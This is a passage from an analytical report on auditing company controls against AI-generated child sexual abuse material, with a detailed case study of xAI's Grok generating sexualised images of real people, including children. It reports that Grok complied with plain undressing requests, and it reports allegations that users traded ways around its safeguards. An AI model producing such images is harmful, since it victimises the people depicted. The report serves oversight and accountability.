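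If 2,000 of the flags are correct and each report takes ten minutes to write, reporting takes 333 hours, twice as long as the reviews. Automating the report forms would therefore save more work than speeding up the reviews, and reviewers under less time pressure should make fewer mistakes.

Removing duplicate images also reduces review time. Only 48% of the images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and NCMEC uses hash matching so that its staff don't have to view a file again once it has been labelled. If the same share of a company's flagged images were unique, showing each image once would cut the 167 hours to 80. Most companies would save less, because NCMEC receives copies of the same picture from many services.

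### Protecting the people who review

A company that asks reviewers to look at child abuse material should expect some of them to suffer lasting effects. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement does not show how common such harm is, and those moderators saw many kinds of violent material.

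The simplest protections for reviewers change how material appears on the screen. In a 2019 experiment with working moderators at Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan found that showing images in grey significantly changed the emotional impact of the work, while blurring the whole picture made the job harder. A review tool can start with a small grey picture, mute any video and let the reviewer reveal only the part they need. These changes may make a person's age harder to judge, so the reviewer must be able to see more when a decision depends on age.

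OpenAI recommends training, support and a well-being programme for reviewers. A company should tell applicants what the work involves, limit reviewers' daily hours, and provide a counsellor who has experience with this material and does not report to the reviewer's manager. Reviewers should be able to move to other work without losing pay. Customer-support staff and engineers should receive the same care, since they may come across abuse images without having agreed to view them.

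## How to judge whether a company's controls work

A company can have every control in the 2024 paper and run most of them badly. Board members, auditors and regulators should therefore ask for dated records and for results from the company's own product, and check some of them, rather than rely on a written policy or a yearly total alone.

### The evidence to ask for

| Control | Ask for | A weak answer |
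|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | A log for each dataset, including fine-tuning data, with lists, tools, thresholds, dates and the number of files removed and reported | "We filter our data for unsafe content" |
| Matching known material | The date of each list's last successful update, and the share of uploads that pass through the check before the model processes them | The name of a matching tool, with no list or date |
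| Image classifier | The share of flags that reviewers confirmed on the company's own traffic, and what they found just below the threshold | The vendor's accuracy on a test set |
| Text checks | Results for whole conversations in every language on offer, and the rate of wrong refusals | A score for single requests in English |
| Tests before release | Dated reports with the product version, number of tests, failures, fixes and retests | "Our experts test every model extensively" |
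| Response to flags | Times from flag to block, review and report, including open cases | An average over closed cases |
| Reports to NCMEC or police | The share that gave a usable location, and any feedback from investigators | The number of reports |
| Accounts and appeals | Successful appeals, and banned users who came back | The number of accounts closed |

The date of the company's last hash list update is the easiest item to check. At the rate the IWF adds to its list, a company whose updates stopped working a month ago is missing about 26,000 hashes, even if its dashboard still shows that matching is on. The auditor can also ask to watch the matching test run with a harmless picture on every upload route the product offers.

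Response times should include open cases. Suppose a company received 1,000 flags last month. Reviewers closed 900 of them in an average of six hours, and the other 100 have been waiting for 20 days. The company can truthfully report an average of six hours, but including the open cases raises the average to 53 hours, and it will keep rising while they stay open.

The share of flags that reviewers confirm is hard to interpret on its own. Amazon's reviewers confirmed 0.4% of its training-data flags, which was acceptable for deleting files but very bad for reporting them. A company can reach a share of 98% by setting the threshold so high that the software flags only the most obvious images.

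The auditor should ask about images that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose reviewers confirmed 400 flagged images as abusive, and another 50,000 images scored slightly too low to be flagged. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of those 50,000 and find six abusive images. That suggests about 300 in the whole group, so the classifier found at most 400 out of 700, or 57%. Because the sample contained only six abusive images, the true total in the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 110 to 650. Even so, the company knows more about its classifier than it would from the vendor's figures alone.

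Most honest test reports contain failures. The auditor can pick three of these failures and ask when the company fixed each one, when it retested, and when it launched the product. If a fix came after the launch, either somebody decided to release the product with a known fault or nobody noticed, and the records should show which.

The auditor should choose the cases, perhaps by drawing 20 flags at random from the log and following each one to its outcome. The scores, times and decisions are enough for this check. An auditor normally has no legal right to look at the flagged images, and a company that offers to show them has a serious problem with its access rules.

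No company knows what share of the abuse on its service it finds. In the US, no company can measure how often its model would produce CSAM without taking a legal risk, because the law has no safe harbour for such tests. A company that admits these limits deserves more trust than one that claims to block 99.9% of abuse.

### Why more reports and more blocked attempts prove little

If a company filed 1,000 reports to NCMEC last year and 2,000 this year, one for each abusive file it found, the number may have doubled because its detection improved or because abuse on its service grew.

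| Explanation | Abusive files on the service | Share found | Files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection | 4,000, then 4,000 | 25%, then 50% | 3,000, then 2,000 |
| More abuse | 4,000, then 8,000 | 25%, then 25% | 3,000, then 6,000 |

A company's public total of abusive files can double because abuse has grown or because its classifier now catches more of it. To tell which, the company can run last year's classifier, at last year's threshold, on this year's uploads. If the old classifier also finds twice as many abusive files as it did last year, the abuse has probably grown.

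The total number of reports a company sends also doesn't show how useful they are. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC complained that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants' CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings* says that only 4% of the dating app Grindr's 111,000 reports, or about 4,400, had location information that investigators could act on. A company that sent 5,000 complete reports would have been more useful despite its much lower total.

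Counts of blocked attempts have a different problem. If a filter blocks *b* harmful attempts and its recall is *r*, the number it misses is:

missed = *b*(1 − *r*) / *r*

A company that blocked 100,000 attempts missed about 1,000 if its recall (the share of all attempts that it blocks) was 99%, and 100,000 if its recall was 50%. The company knows how many attempts it blocked, but usually not its recall. The count may also include innocent requests, or one person trying the same thing 40 times. Publishing how many accounts made the attempts, and how many of those accounts the company later found had succeeded, would be more informative.

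### The first year of the 2024 commitments

In October 2025 Thorn reported what companies had done in the first year after committing to its principles. The companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create abuse images, and showed users millions of prevention messages. They also filtered several training datasets and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports. Thorn concluded that its approach is effective when companies apply it "with intention and rigor".

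The totals show that companies did some of what they had promised, but not whether it was effective. Thorn does not report how many attempts succeeded, how many abusive models stayed online, or what the numbers were a year earlier. The reports to NCMEC cover both AI-generated and other abuse material, so many may have nothing to do with generative AI. Thorn also discloses that it relied partly on unverified data from the companies themselves.

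The gaps Thorn named are more useful to an auditor. Search engines and sites that host other people's models do not consistently assess what they offer or remove abusive tools from their results. Thorn also wants more independent evaluation, because outsiders can find faults that an internal team misses. Thorn has a commercial reason to recommend specialist tools, but it had little to gain from exaggerating its partners' failings.

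Individual companies' reports should be the next place to look. Stability AI, for example, committed to publishing a transparency report every year from 2025, but its list of commitments contains no results. A board member at any signatory can ask for the latest report and compare it with the table above. Signing is weak evidence that a company's controls work, as Invoke's unusable reports to NCMEC showed.

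### What Grok produced

The best-known failure of these controls involves Grok, a chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company was not among the 2024 signatories and is now part of SpaceX. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, Musk's social network X added Grok in December 2024, at first for paying subscribers. They could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and the result appeared as a public reply. In December 2025, X opened image generation to all its users. People began asking Grok to undress others in ordinary photographs, including some of children.

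xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) explains that users who did not pay could no longer generate or edit images. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 14 January X said it had also stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

The most widely cited estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group analysed a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had generated, and scaled up the results (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It estimated that between 29 December and 8 January, Grok created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

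The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could matter more. About 13,000 of the sampled images were sexualised, so if the group mistook one adult in 400 for a child, about a third of those 100 images would show adults. The group could also have mistaken older teenagers for adults. The estimate excludes images that users made in Grok's separate app or website and never posted on X.

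*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the 23,000 images CSAM. This goes further than the study does, because a sexualised image of a child does not always meet the legal definition. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a lower overall figure of at least 1.8 million in nine days, but counts only images of women. Even if a third of the hundred were adults, Grok would still have posted more than 10,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

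### Whether the company's changes worked

The changes seem to have reduced the number of images. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. According to the Washington State Attorney General, a large group of state attorneys general accepted that the volume appeared to have fallen but wanted assurance that the safeguards would last. They also asked xAI to let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). That control would protect people without requiring software to estimate anyone's age.

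The measure that X announced on 14 January covered only one route to the image generator. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through the app and the website. Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still online. These findings are good evidence that the safeguards against undressing people remained weak. They don't measure how often Grok generated such images of children, and that rate may have fallen much further.

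### The investigations

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January and had made no findings by its last update, on 14 October. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images. It set aside the question of children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

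Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI, the company that built Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* dates that decision to 3 February. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes Ofcom's plan to test Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. If Ofcom publishes the results, they could be better evidence than the company's own statements.

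On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case on whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still pending in early December. California's attorney general also opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

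Some lawmakers acted without waiting for these cases. A Minnesota ban on tools for making sexualised images of people without their consent took effect on 1 August, and TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports that xAI failed to stop it in court. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December.

### The lawsuits

Victims have brought several proposed class actions, lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the same position. The first, filed in California in January, has four plaintiffs. Three are X users who found altered pictures of themselves in the first days of 2026. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise photographs of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X. xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, arguing that the three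 users had agreed to sue there when they clicked "Got it" on X's terms and kept using their accounts. The judge refused both requests in September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI's safeguards were adequate.

Three Tennessee teenagers filed a second case, also called *Doe v. xAI*, on 16 March. As Quartz reports, they allege that a man made explicit images of them through another company's app, which had licensed Grok. If so, no check on X would have protected them, and xAI also needed to check requests from its business customers. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) want the case to cover everyone in the US whose real childhood images Grok turned into sexual ones.

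More plaintiffs have since joined, including a girl who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make sexual images of her and that xAI sent NCMEC a single report about it. She claims that the report contained none of the images and that xAI did not supply the man's IP address even after officials had asked for it several times (Michigan Public, 2026). A court has not tested her account, but auditors should look for this kind of case when they draw reports at random.

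In November, Oregon and Virginia sued under their consumer-protection laws. They accuse the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent abuse images (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). This approach should interest any board because it uses a company's public assurances as evidence against it. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. Both states rely heavily on news reports, so their complaints are less independent of the press coverage than they may seem.

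### Grok's controls one by one

The table separates what is well supported from what opponents allege.

| Control | Known or alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Known: X's three annual risk reports to the EU left out Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item" (Vergnolle) | Whether xAI assessed the risk elsewhere |
| Training data | Alleged: xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs | How xAI screens its data |
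| Matching uploads | Matching could not have recognised ordinary family photographs | Whether Grok checks uploads, and against which lists |
| Instructions to the model | Alleged: they told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "girl" need not mean a child (OPB) | How far they affected image requests |
| Prompt and output checks | Alleged: inadequate. The company says it checks every prompt and every image (Silverman) | When the checks began and what they miss |
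| Tests before release | Alleged: too little red-teaming and no adequate outside evaluation (Silverman) | What xAI tested and found |
| Monitoring | Alleged: users openly traded ways around the limits, and the companies reacted slowly (OPB) | How long each fix took |
| Removal | Estimated: nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in the study were still public a week or more later (Silverman) | How quickly X removed the others |
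| Reports | Known: NCMEC said investigators could not act on over 90% as first sent, and later said they had improved | How many concerned images that Grok made |

Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises an August lawsuit that makes this allegation about Grok's training data. No public evidence confirms the allegation, and only xAI's data logs could show whether it is true.

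The risk reports are the strongest evidence that somebody could have caught the failure in advance. A regulator who read them before December 2025 could have noticed that they had no entry for the product's image editor. The size of Grok's safety team was another possible warning. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team had two or three people for most of 2025.

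The total number of reports a company makes needs explaining, as xAI's figures show. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, xAI made more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and more than 127,000 in the first part of 2026. Oregon also says that xAI and X together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January, a rise of 88%. Grok's new users probably account for some of that rise. But the reports cover all kinds of suspected child exploitation on both services, and public attention may have led X to search harder, so the rise does not measure what Grok produced.

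### The company's defence

xAI blames the people who made the images, saying in a statement quoted by Silverman that they deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, that it suspends accounts and notifies the police, and that offenders should be prosecuted. In July it also sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate CSAM, its first such case against a user, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wifredo Fernández, who handles xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate that the company has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

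If the plaintiffs are right that requests as plain as "Remove her clothes" worked, circumvention doesn't explain the worst weeks well. Users who make abuse images are still responsible for their crimes, and no filter stops everyone. It is unclear what share of the images of children came from plain requests, but xAI could find out from its own logs.

xAI could have tested for this fault lawfully before December 2025. Adult employees could have volunteered photographs of themselves, and testers could have asked Grok to undress them. If it had complied, xAI would have known that its editor undressed real people on request, without anyone uploading a picture of a child. A regulator should ask xAI whether it ran such a test, on what date, and who saw the result before the launch.
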